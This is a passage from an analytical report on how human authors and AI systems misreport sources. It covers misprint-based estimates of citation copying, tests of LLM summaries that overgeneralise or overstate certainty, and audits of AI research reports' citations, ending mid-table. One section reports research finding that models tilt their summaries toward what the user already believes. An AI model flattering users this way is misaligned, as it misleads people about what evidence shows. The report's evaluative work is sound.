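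The citation counts cannot show how much the letter contributed to the opioid epidemic. Citations more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin went on sale, so the drug's arrival may have increased both the citations and the prescriptions. The 81% omission rate is also not typical, because researchers study the citations of a single paper when they already suspect a problem. Baethge and Jergas left such studies out of their meta-analysis for this reason.

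Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, looked for similar drift on a much larger scale. They matched each of 13 million sentences that cite a paper with the most similar finding in that paper. A trained model scored each match from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). In one analysis, they compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim from the same original. One paper in each pair also cited an intermediary, a paper that had itself cited the original. Papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 points lower, and they scored even lower when the intermediary had described the original poorly. Chen and colleagues call this a "telephone effect", after the game in which a whispered message changes as it passes from person to person.

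The effect is small, and citing an intermediary does not prove that an author borrowed its wording. The score also measures overreach poorly. One paper claimed that playing music and talking to a baby before birth "might prevent" autistic traits, although its source reported only an association. Chen and colleagues give this pair, which scored 4.15, as an example of high fidelity. They acknowledge that their score does not correspond directly to miscitation.

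### Whether authors read what they cite

Authors who have not read a paper can easily misreport it. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, used misprints in reference lists to estimate how often authors cite papers they have not read. Two authors are unlikely to make the same mistake in a page number independently, so a repeated mistake suggests copying. By late 2002, a famous physics paper from 1973 had 4,301 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year. There were only 45 different misprints among them, and one appeared 78 times.

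On this evidence, 45 authors made a new misprint and the other 151 copied one. Each misprint therefore led to an average of 151 ÷ 45, or about 3.36, copies. If authors copy correct references just as often as faulty ones, every reference taken from the original paper also leads to 3.36 copies. The share of references taken from the original, *R*, is then

*R* = 1 ÷ (1 + 3.36) = 45 ÷ 196 ≈ 0.23

Allowing for new errors made while copying lowers this estimate to 0.22. The estimates for twelve physics papers ranged from 0.11 to 0.58, and Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that authors copy about 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

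Critics pointed out other ways for a misprint to recur. Some authors repeat their own misprints from one paper to the next, and adjusting for this raises the estimate for the 1973 paper from 23% to 29%. Certain slips may also be more likely than others, but chance could explain the most common misprint only if about 40% of all authors who made a slip had made that one. The citation database also introduced some errors. Of 88 apparent misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up, 16 were correct in the articles themselves. These effects seem too small to overturn the finding that copying is common, at least for celebrated papers. Simkin and Roychowdhury's model implies less copying for papers with few citations.

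Inferring from a copied reference that the author did not read the paper is a bigger step. An author can read a paper carefully and still copy its volume and page number from someone else's list, because that is quicker than typing them out. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit they cannot rule this out, but consider non-reading the simplest explanation. Convenience seems an equally simple one. In the survey reported in *GhostCite*, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting entries in BibTeX, a common bibliography format, without checking them. This is evidence of careless bibliographies, but those authors may still have read every paper they cited.

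An author who copies a reference without reading the paper may still describe it correctly by relying on a good review. If most authors had not read the papers they cite, an error rate of about 17% would mean that most of their second-hand descriptions were accurate. Conversely, Jergas and Baethge suspect that some authors read a paper and see in it what they would like it to say.

### Setting a human rate beside an AI rate

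The 16.9% figure is a better benchmark for AI systems than the older 25.4%, because its denominator is close to the claim-citation pair that auditors of AI output usually count. But it includes other errors besides overreach, such as irrelevant sources, wrong numbers and, in some studies, secondary citations. Auditors who check only whether an AI system's source supports a sentence would accept a secondary citation, such as a review cited in place of the original study, if the review supported the sentence. The categories "major" and "minor" don't separate exaggeration from other errors, so doing that would require re-examining the original statements.

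Measured error rates can depend as much on the grading rules as on the authors' accuracy. The 52% failure rate that Onweller and colleagues found for GPT-5.4 is about three times the human rate, but it counts citations the judge was uncertain about as failures. Specialists checking medical papers have often been more lenient. In their own earlier study, Baethge and a colleague accepted references for a sentence of the form "for a long time psychiatrists have debated" some topic if the cited papers were examples of the debate. Strictly, the sentence needs a source showing that the debate has gone on for a long time. Human raters may also pass a statement that repeats causal language from the source's abstract, even if the study didn't justify that language.

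The texts also differ. Most of the medical studies sampled original, peer-reviewed research articles by specialists, while an AI system may write for a general reader and cite news stories or company websites. The mix of claims matters too, because a system that cites sources for many simple facts, such as dates and places, can have a low overall error rate and still exaggerate most of the research findings it reports.

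Human error rates in other sciences are similar. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Cobb and colleagues of 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals, which found that about 19% of the claims left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the cited work. In ecology, Jergas and Baethge describe a study of 306 references in which 7.2% did not support the statement and another 11.1% were ambiguous. It is therefore reasonable to expect a substantial human error rate in scientific writing generally, but law and journalism need their own baselines. Even within medicine, the prediction interval is so wide that an AI error rate of 10% or 40% in a single specialty would fall within the range expected of human authors.

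A fair comparison needs statements by human authors and by an AI system in the same study. An auditor could collect both on the same topics, citing the same kinds of source, and remove any signs of who wrote them. The same specialists would then grade them all under one set of rules. The human statements should preferably date from before 2023, because later papers may contain AI-generated text and references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, found that references invented by language models are entering the scientific literature on a large scale. Baethge and Jergas suspect that their own estimate may be among the last that AI has left largely unaffected.

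## Testing AI summaries of a single study

A model summarising a single paper doesn't have to search for or choose a source. Human authors may misreport a paper because they never read it, but the model has the text in its input. If the summary claims more than the paper does, the model introduced the overstatement while summarising, and an auditor can find it by comparing two short texts.

### How Peters and Chin-Yee coded generalisations

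In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested how far ten models widen a study's conclusions when summarizing it. They used 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*, as well as 100 full-length clinical articles. The models produced 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of articles.

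Two coders read the result claims in every original and every summary. They marked generics, which are present-tense statements about a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%" ("Parental warmth is protective"). They also marked any result in the present tense, because "reduced" describes a sample while "reduces" extends the finding to people now, and any recommendation, such as advice to offer a treatment. A text with any of these features counted as generalised; otherwise it counted as restricted. A summary overgeneralised if it was generalised but its original was restricted.

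A third researcher, who did not know where each text came from, recoded 100 of them. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, far above the 0.20 that Wührl and colleagues' annotators reached when judging which of two findings was more general. The coders here were judging grammar, which is easier to agree on than meaning.

The coders treated the original's wording as the standard and did not ask whether the study justified it. They also counted large and small changes alike. One trial found that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3, a model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, which leaves out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. Another abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly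 more extra heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them, a smaller change that many careful readers would accept.

Verb tense strongly affects the score. Generics are in the present tense by definition, so a summary that contains one also makes a present-tense claim. In the breakdown for the four older models, the number of overgeneralisations equals the number of shifts from past to present tense under every prompt. The sentence "dulaglutide was a safe and effective treatment" would pass as restricted, even though it omits the placebo. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers make their systems summarise results in the past tense. This would improve the score, but it might not restore the missing conditions.

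### Reading the 26–73% and the 4.85

The paper's best-known finding is that ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. These figures come from the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which were already generalised. When ChatGPT-4o was simply asked for a summary, 65 of its 100 summaries were generalised, 45 more than the number of generalised abstracts. The table gives this difference for the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested with all three prompts.

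| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The models could overgeneralise only the 80 abstracts that were restricted, so LLaMA's 73 overgeneralisations under the accuracy prompt are 91% of the possible cases. In the multidisciplinary half of the sample, 88 of the 100 abstracts were already generalised, so the models could overgeneralise at most 12.

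Peters and Chin-Yee report their comparisons as odds ratios, which readers can easily mistake for larger effects. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For LLaMA 3.3, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 39 times those for the original abstracts, but the number of generalised texts rose from 20 to 89 under the plain request, which is about four and a half times as many.

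The same caution applies to the comparison with human writers. All 100 clinical articles had summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, written by specialists for doctors. Those summaries did not differ reliably from the articles in how often they generalised. For summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined, the odds of generalising were 4.85 times those for the human summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely". But if three in ten human summaries generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about two in three of the models' summaries did, slightly more than twice the human rate.

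The result also depends heavily on the model. The odds ratio against the human summaries was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers used it through its API, and about 29 for DeepSeek. They tested no Claude model in this comparison, although Claude's summaries of abstracts had stayed closest to the originals. They also note that press officers, who have more reason to promote a finding, might generalise more than specialists writing for doctors.

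### Why asking for accuracy may backfire

The accuracy prompt, which told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Only Claude did better with it. The "step by step" prompt had no reliable effect overall. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the accuracy prompt's effect to how trying not to think of a pink elephant makes people think of one more often, but they stress that this explanation is untested.

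A more mundane explanation is that the prompt didn't name the error. "Dulaglutide is effective" contains no obvious inaccuracy, so a request to avoid inaccuracies wouldn't specifically prompt a model to mention the placebo. Summary length could also matter, because a single generalised sentence puts the whole summary in the generalised category. If the accuracy prompt led to longer summaries, they had more chances to include such a sentence, and the statistical analysis did not adjust for length.

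### What later tests find for newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee began testing the four oldest models in early 2024 and tested the other six in March 2025, so all ten are now well out of date. Newer models mostly had a larger excess than older ones. With a plain request, the excess on medical abstracts rose from 31 for LLaMA 2 to 69 for LLaMA 3.3, though ChatGPT-4.5, at 21, did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers recommend Claude because none of its three versions differed significantly from the originals. But its excess rose from –1 for Claude 2 to 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A test on 100 abstracts can easily miss a difference of that size, so the non-significant result is only weak evidence that Claude 3.7 was faithful.

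These results are about the models tested, not AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of AI evaluations blur this distinction by turning a finding about a particular model into a claim about AI as a class.

Some later evidence is encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on questions about individual papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers each, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven. But the study counted omissions separately, and the larger models omitted more than the smaller ones. An answer that left out the limits on a finding could well have been counted as an omission, so this result does not contradict the earlier one.

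### Whether models keep "may" and "suggests"

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether more recent models overstate certainty, a type of overreach that coding for generics misses. In one of their examples, a radiology report says that lung disease may explain an empty space visible on an X-ray, and a small open model's paraphrase presents the disease as the definite explanation.

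Their measure compares the certainty of the original text, *c*(*x*ₒ), with that of the model's version, *c*(*x*ₘ):

δ = *c*(*x*ₘ) − *c*(*x*ₒ)

Certainty distortion is the share of text pairs in which δ is not zero. The researchers compare the two texts directly instead of calculating each one's certainty separately. They show both to another model, gpt-5.4-mini, without revealing which is the original, and ask which one states the main finding with more certainty. They then repeat the question with the texts in reverse order. If the model picks a different text each time, the pair counts as a tie.

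This direct comparison suits the task better than the trained certainty scores described earlier. When Belem and colleagues deliberately varied the certainty of texts, scores of that kind were uniformly high and often didn't reflect the change. That may partly explain why the 18 models in Abu Ahmad and colleagues' study scored so nearly alike. The direct comparison is still unreliable to some degree, because people disagree about how certain a text is. Agreement among 129 annotators was low (alpha about 0.25), though the judging model matched their consensus better than the average annotator did.

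The researchers gave models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. When asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed its certainty in 37.5% to 64% of outputs. They distorted findings more when rewriting them as if for *The New York Times*. These are the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies:

| Model, rewriting findings as news | Certainty changed | More certain | Less certain |
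|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Only the "more certain" column is evidence of overreach. GPT-5.4 understated findings twice as often as it overstated them, so its 46.1% is far higher than its exaggeration rate. Human journalists changed the certainty of the same findings in 23.9% of cases, but this is only a rough comparison because they may have known more about the studies and had other aims.

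The bias toward greater certainty is clearer in tests on whole abstracts. Five smaller or older models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in 500 abstracts, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they have not fully checked the method that matches each claim with its counterpart in the model's output.

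Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% were more certain than the originals after one round and 40% after five. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round.

A common piece of technical advice is to lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, but the two studies disagree about whether this helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found more distortion at temperature 0, mostly towards greater certainty. Belem's study used different models and measured certainty instead of scope, so both results may be right, but a low temperature is not a dependable safeguard.

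Belem and colleagues also tested adding instructions to the prompt. Telling models to preserve meaning and not to hallucinate reduced distortion but barely changed the balance between increases and decreases in certainty. Adding an instruction to preserve certainty roughly balanced the two, but about 40% of the rewrites were still more certain or less certain than the source.

### Abstracts that already overreach

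All these comparisons take the original text as the standard, but the original may claim too much. In August 2026, Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that examined 194,631 social science articles. Like the hypothetical sleep study, these articles were based on cross-sectional data. On average, 46% of them used causal language in the title or abstract. The annual rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024, according to the study's abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026).

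A trained model classified the articles. According to Silicon Canals, a technology news site, the labels used to train it missed some causal language that expert coders found, so 46% may be slightly too low. The site also reports that when two of the researchers checked a sample from prestigious journals, only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional. Some of the rest may have had designs that justified a causal claim, which would make 46% too high. The rate was higher in journals above the median of a standard ranking (54.4%) than in those below it (43.3%).

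A summary can match its abstract and still overreach, because the abstract itself may claim more than the study's design supports. Suppose 46 of 100 cross-sectional studies have abstracts that make causal claims. A model that preserves every abstract's wording will produce 46 causal summaries, and an auditor who compares them with the abstracts will find no errors. A second model that also turns 9 of the other 54 abstracts into causal claims will produce 55 causal summaries, but the auditor will find only 9 errors. This comparison measures only the overreach the model adds. Readers who want to know how many summaries to distrust need the total, which requires checking each summary against the study's design.

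Medical abstracts have a similar problem called spin, which means presenting results in a way that misleads readers about how well a treatment works. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites manual audits that found spin in 47–71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field. These figures cover only unsuccessful trials, whose authors have the most to gain from a favourable description.

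The evidence is mixed on whether models overstate findings less when given the full text, where papers usually discuss their limitations at length. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion, mainly in fields outside the social sciences and humanities. The study used one model and a small set of journals from a single publisher. Isch and colleagues, working with social science articles, found no evidence that summaries of full texts differed from summaries of abstracts. The full texts often contained the same overstatement. In a sample of 100 articles, all 25 with an unhedged causal claim in the title or abstract repeated the claim in the body.

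### How instructions changed the causal claims

Isch and colleagues asked five models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) to summarise 100 articles using four prompts. Silicon Canals reports that two of the prompts made every model use unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. One asked for plain language at the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old and the other asked for the study's real-world significance, both of which ordinary users might well request.

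A prompt that asked for caution reduced causal language in every model except GPT-4.1, and the rate of causal claims averaged 5.0% across the five models. Many of the abstracts made causal claims themselves, so this low rate means that the cautious summaries often corrected their sources. An audit that used the abstract as its standard would count those corrections as understatement.

The caution prompt worked and Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt failed, which is hard to explain unless the wording or the models made the difference. An instruction to be cautious clearly applies to causal verbs, whereas an instruction to avoid inaccuracies doesn't single out any phrase. Most of the models given the caution prompt were also at least a year newer. Nobody has yet tried both prompts on the same models with the same coding, though the experiment would cost little to run.

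In a separate test, GPT-4.1 summarised abstracts in their original causal wording, and 99.3% of its summaries were causal too. When the researchers rewrote the abstracts in purely associational language, 89.8% of the summaries were still causal. The rate fell to 41.7% when they kept the causal wording but added a note explaining that a cross-sectional study cannot establish a cause. For this model, adding the note reduced causal summaries much more than rewording the abstract did. An auditor should therefore not assume that a summary will keep the source's careful wording.

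### Summaries that change with the user

An AI model may also summarize the same paper differently for different people. Isch and Jennings examined this in *Narrative License and Model Sycophancy in LLM Summaries of Scientific Work*, presented at the 2026 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. *Narrative License*, a page by their research group, Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, defines narrative license as language more certain, general or dramatic than the evidence supports. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes. The lab found that models can shift their summaries towards the attitudes of the person asking.

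The lab gives no figure for the size of the shift, but the shift is still a reason to doubt tests that use only neutral requests. For example, a survey might find that students who use social media more report slightly more anxiety. An AI might tell a parent who is convinced that social media harms teenagers that the study confirms it, and tell a sceptic that the study found almost nothing. To detect this, an auditor could request each summary three times, once neutrally and once from each side, and report how often the strength of the claim changes.

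### Whether lay readers are better off without qualifiers

Most people who ask for a summary want something shorter and simpler than the original, so some detail has to go. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that models often relax the linguistic constraints of a scientific abstract, and that the purpose of the summary determines whether this is a serious failure or a mismatch of genres. Peters and Chin-Yee partly agree, noting that generics can make complex information more accessible and that the evidence sometimes justifies them.

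In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), people with backgrounds in science and engineering, not lay readers, preferred the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. Much of the simplification replaced technical terms such as "NP-hard" with everyday paraphrases, which a writer can do while still mentioning who took part in a study.

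*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how people read unqualified claims. The researchers showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople, defined as people without a postgraduate degree, and 240 experts. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense ("reduced") or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Participants rated on five-point scales how widely the conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use it or read more about it. The researchers also put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

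Laypeople rated generics as applying more widely than psychologists did, by about 0.3 points, and more widely than biomedical researchers did, by about 0.5 points. A scientist may use "statins reduce the risk" as shorthand for a result in a particular group of patients, but a lay reader is more likely to apply it to everyone. Dropping the qualifier is therefore riskier in a lay summary than in one for specialists. The two models rated generics as more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did.

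The experiment also gives little reason to think that qualifiers reduce a writer's credibility. Participants rated the past tense only 0.05 points more credible than the generic. Hedged versions scored 0.14 points lower. When the researchers asked how best to report a significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests", 16% chose the past tense and 6% chose the bare generic. Laypeople and experts had similar preferences. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its answers, often with the explanation that non-experts would find it easiest to use, although most non-experts in the survey chose a different wording.

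Participants disliked the word "might", and one said that a conclusion that uses it "doesn't need any study at all". This is similar to the earlier objection to "Longer sleep may improve students' concentration".

Isch and colleagues' experiment with human readers is less favourable to qualifiers. They recruited 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree and gave most of them one of four versions of a real abstract. The participants then summarised the study in their own words. Silicon Canals gives the share of summaries that made a causal claim in each group:

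| Version of the abstract | Causal summaries |
|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% |
| Original with a note on the limits of the method | 64.2% |
| Original with the note and critical feedback labelled as AI | 59.4% |
| Rewritten in associational language | 49.6% |

The drop to 64.2% was not statistically significant, so a note at the end of an AI summary may do little for a reader if the main sentence still says that one thing causes another. A similar note did have a large effect on GPT-4.1. Changing the sentence itself prevented about three in ten of the causal summaries, but half the participants still described a cause after reading an abstract that claimed none.

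The researchers also asked readers indirectly whether changing one factor would change the outcome, and none of the altered versions made a significant difference to their answers. The evidence that accurate wording improves what readers say about a study is thus stronger than the evidence that it changes what they believe, so the objection has some merit when a qualifier is long or technical. It is much weaker for the qualifiers that matter most in a lay summary, because "in a survey of students, those who slept longer reported" takes no specialist knowledge and is only a few words longer than "sleep improves".

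## Scoring the citations in AI answers and research reports

An auditor checking a summary of a single paper knows which text to compare it with. But AI search engines and deep research agents choose their own sources and may cite dozens in one report, so the auditor has to decide which source goes with which sentence, what counts as one claim, and how to treat a sentence that cites nothing. Researchers have made these decisions differently, and their published failure rates range from 11% to 93%.

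### The "according to" test

Much of this work goes back to the "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) standard, which Rashkin and colleagues set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023). Annotators first check that they can understand a sentence in its context. They then put "according to the source" in front of it and ask whether a typical reader would accept the result. If the source is the hypothetical sleep survey, "According to the survey, students who slept longer reported slightly better concentration" passes.

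AIS tests whether a sentence matches what the source states, which is a slightly weaker requirement than the source supporting it. Benchmarks in this tradition count a claim as supported if the cited page asserts it, so they miss overstatements made by the source itself.

Human annotation is slow, and in 2023 Gao, Yen, Yu and Chen automated a similar check in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, which introduced a benchmark called ALCE. A model receives a question and a set of retrieved passages, and must cite passages for each statement in its answer. The checker is a second model trained in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another. Write φ(*P*, *s*) = 1 if the checker decides that passage *P* entails statement *s*, and 0 if it doesn't. For a statement *s* with a set of citations *C*:

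- The recall of *s* is 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all passages in *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* in *C* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(the other passages in *C* joined together, *s*) = 1.
- The precision of *c* is 1 if *s* has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

An answer's citation recall is the average over its statements, and its citation precision is the average over its citations. The answer below has four sentences and five sources, labelled A to E.

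| Sentence | Sources cited | What the sources contain | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "A survey asked 80 first-year students about their sleep and concentration." | A | A is the sleep survey | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2. "Longer sleep improves students' concentration." | A | A reports only a correlation | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 3. "Doctors advise adults to sleep at least seven hours a night." | B, C | B gives this advice; C is about sleep and mood | 1 | 1 of 2 |
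| 4. "Northern University starts lectures at 8 a.m. and Southern University at 10 a.m." | D, E | Each is one university's timetable | 1 | 2 of 2 |

Three of the four sentences have support, so citation recall is 75%. Four of the six citations are precise, so citation precision is about 67%. Source C counts as irrelevant because it doesn't support the advice and B is enough without it. Neither timetable alone supports the fourth sentence, but the sentence loses its support if either is removed, so both are precise.

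The overreaching sentence lowers the answer's recall by 25 points. "Longer sleep cures migraine" or a sentence with no citation would lower it by the same amount. Deleting the citation from the second sentence would leave recall at 75% and raise precision to 80%. It would be better to write that students who slept longer reported slightly better concentration, which would bring recall to 100% and precision to 83%. A lenient checker that accepted "improves" would give the original answer those same scores, so ALCE's scores depend on the checker's accuracy.

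### Medical answers and graded ratings

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, which applied similar scoring to links the models had chosen themselves. Seven models answered 800 medical questions. An automated pipeline split the answers into statements and compared them with the cited pages, checking about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements and nearly half of the responses lacked full support.

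A rate per response is easy to confuse with a rate per statement. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports what appears to be the same 50–90% range as a share of statements, which makes the models look much worse. The two rates differ widely in the paper's own data on Google's AI-written search summaries, where 11.0% of the claims failed the check but 58% of the summaries contained at least one failed claim.

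Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that checking only whether the sources entail a sentence is a poor proxy for citation quality, even if the check allows one grade between yes and no. Their raters and automatic judges also see the user's question, the rest of the answer and the other documents the system retrieved. With that context, a judge can recognise that a sentence merely repeats the question and needs no citation, or that the system retrieved a better source and didn't cite it.

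Finer ratings would distinguish "may improve" from "proves", which ALCE's scores cannot do. But a general rating of citation quality also falls when a source is redundant or second-best, so it would not show how often claims go further than their sources. To measure that, an auditor has to rate separately whether each claim is stronger than its source supports.

### An audit of live research reports

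Onweller and colleagues designed their three tests (working link, relevant page, supported facts) for long reports that cite the open web. They gave each of 14 models the same task of researching a question with web search and writing a report with links in the text. A program that uses no language model then splits the report into sentences and pairs each one with its links. Another program fetches every linked page, and a language model judges whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the facts in the sentence. The researchers calibrated the judging model by reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts by hand.

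| Model | Facts supported | Page on topic | Link works | Queries that yielded a cited report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | 91.1% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 92.3% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 89.8% | 99.2% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.2% | 83.9% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Codex | 54.1% | 91.9% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
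| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% | 88.3% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5% | 80.7% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.7% | 93.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2% | 82.9% | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 51.4% | 64.9% | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.3% | 60.6% | 80.8% | 30.0% |
| OSS-120B | 24.4% | 68.7% | 83.9% | 40.0% |

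Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models. Models differed far more on the facts test, where pass rates ranged from 39% to 77% of citations among the 11 frontier models (all but the last three rows). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below the older Opus 4.5, so newer models were not always better.

The ranking is less certain than the precise scores make it look. The paper describes a set of 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3%, 96.7% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 questions. They do match whole numbers of successes out of 30. If each model answered only 30 questions, Pixtral Large's score for facts, which is higher than GPT-5.4's, is based on five reports.

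In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited the number of tool calls, such as searches, that an agent could make. The table shows the share of citations that passed the facts test.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

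The average for the two models fell from 79% to 37%. That is a drop of 42 percentage points, or slightly more than half, not 42% as the paper states. The drop was much larger for GPT-5.4 (62 points) than for Claude (22 points). The rates for working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92% throughout, so an auditor who checked only those would have missed the decline.

The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model mixes up facts as it gathers more pages. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler cause. An agent limited to two calls can probably write only a short report of simple facts, while one with 150 can attempt detailed claims that are harder to support. Separating the two explanations would require holding the claims constant while varying the amount of searching. The starting scores may also be unreliable because the samples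 may be small. For example, 78.6% is what 11 passes out of 14 would give.

### How many of the failures could be overreach

The facts test doesn't separate overreach from other failures, but the topic test gives a rough upper limit on the share of failures that could be overreach, because overreach requires a relevant source. For GPT-5.4, 93.7% of citations led to an on-topic page and 47.7% passed the facts test. If every citation to an off-topic page also failed the facts test, then 46.0% of citations led to an on-topic page but failed the facts test. Those citations make up 88% of GPT-5.4's failures. The same calculation gives upper limits of 63% to 82% for the other frontier models. The true share could be as low as zero, because a citation to an on-topic page can also fail when the page contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it.

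Some failures probably come from the way the program assigns links to sentences. It applies a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences in the passage that have no link. Suppose a writer gives two sentences of background, then a finding with a link to the study that reported it. The program tests all three sentences against that study. If the study doesn't cover the background, two of the three sentences fail, even though the study supports the finding. The rule is reasonable because writers often use one reference for several sentences, but it makes the failure rate a poor estimate of how often writers exaggerate.

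The judge may also have missed evidence further down a page. For the topic test, it received only the first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. The paper mentions no such limit for the facts test, but if the same limit applied, a claim taken from the results section of a long article would count as absent from it. An auditor can guard against this by having someone check a sample of the failures against the full text.

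### Where overreach falls in finer schemes

Jeong's audit of biomedical agents has a middle grade, "partial support", that probably contains much of the overreach. The share of citations given this grade depends heavily on the judge. GLM-5.1 gave it to 46.7% of the real citations and Claude Opus 4.7 to 28.1%, which accounts for the two figures given earlier. Jeong had 25 of the partial cases judged again as a strict yes or no, and ten failed under a rule that rejected papers that were tangential, studied the wrong population or pointed in the wrong direction. If the same proportion of Opus 4.7's partial cases failed, the failure rate would rise by about 11 percentage points. Only some of these failures would be overreach, and 25 cases are too few for a firm estimate.

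People may be more lenient than the models. In a blind check of 50 citations, chosen to include many disputed ones, a reader without medical expertise rejected 6, Opus 4.7 rejected 11 and GLM-5.1 rejected 18. Jeong suggests that either the models are too strict or the reader accepted papers that were on the right topic but didn't establish the specific claim. Settling the disagreement would require experts.

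Jeong's audit also revealed two possible sources of error in benchmarks. In a first pass, the software counted a record as missing whenever the database temporarily refused a request, which overstated fabrication more than tenfold. AI-written reference answers, which many benchmarks use as a standard, were also unreliable. Nearly all the papers they cited existed, but about 74% didn't support the claim.

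Xu and colleagues used five labels for AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they submitted 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 overviews. A model split the overviews into 98,020 checkable claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
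| Clear | A page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
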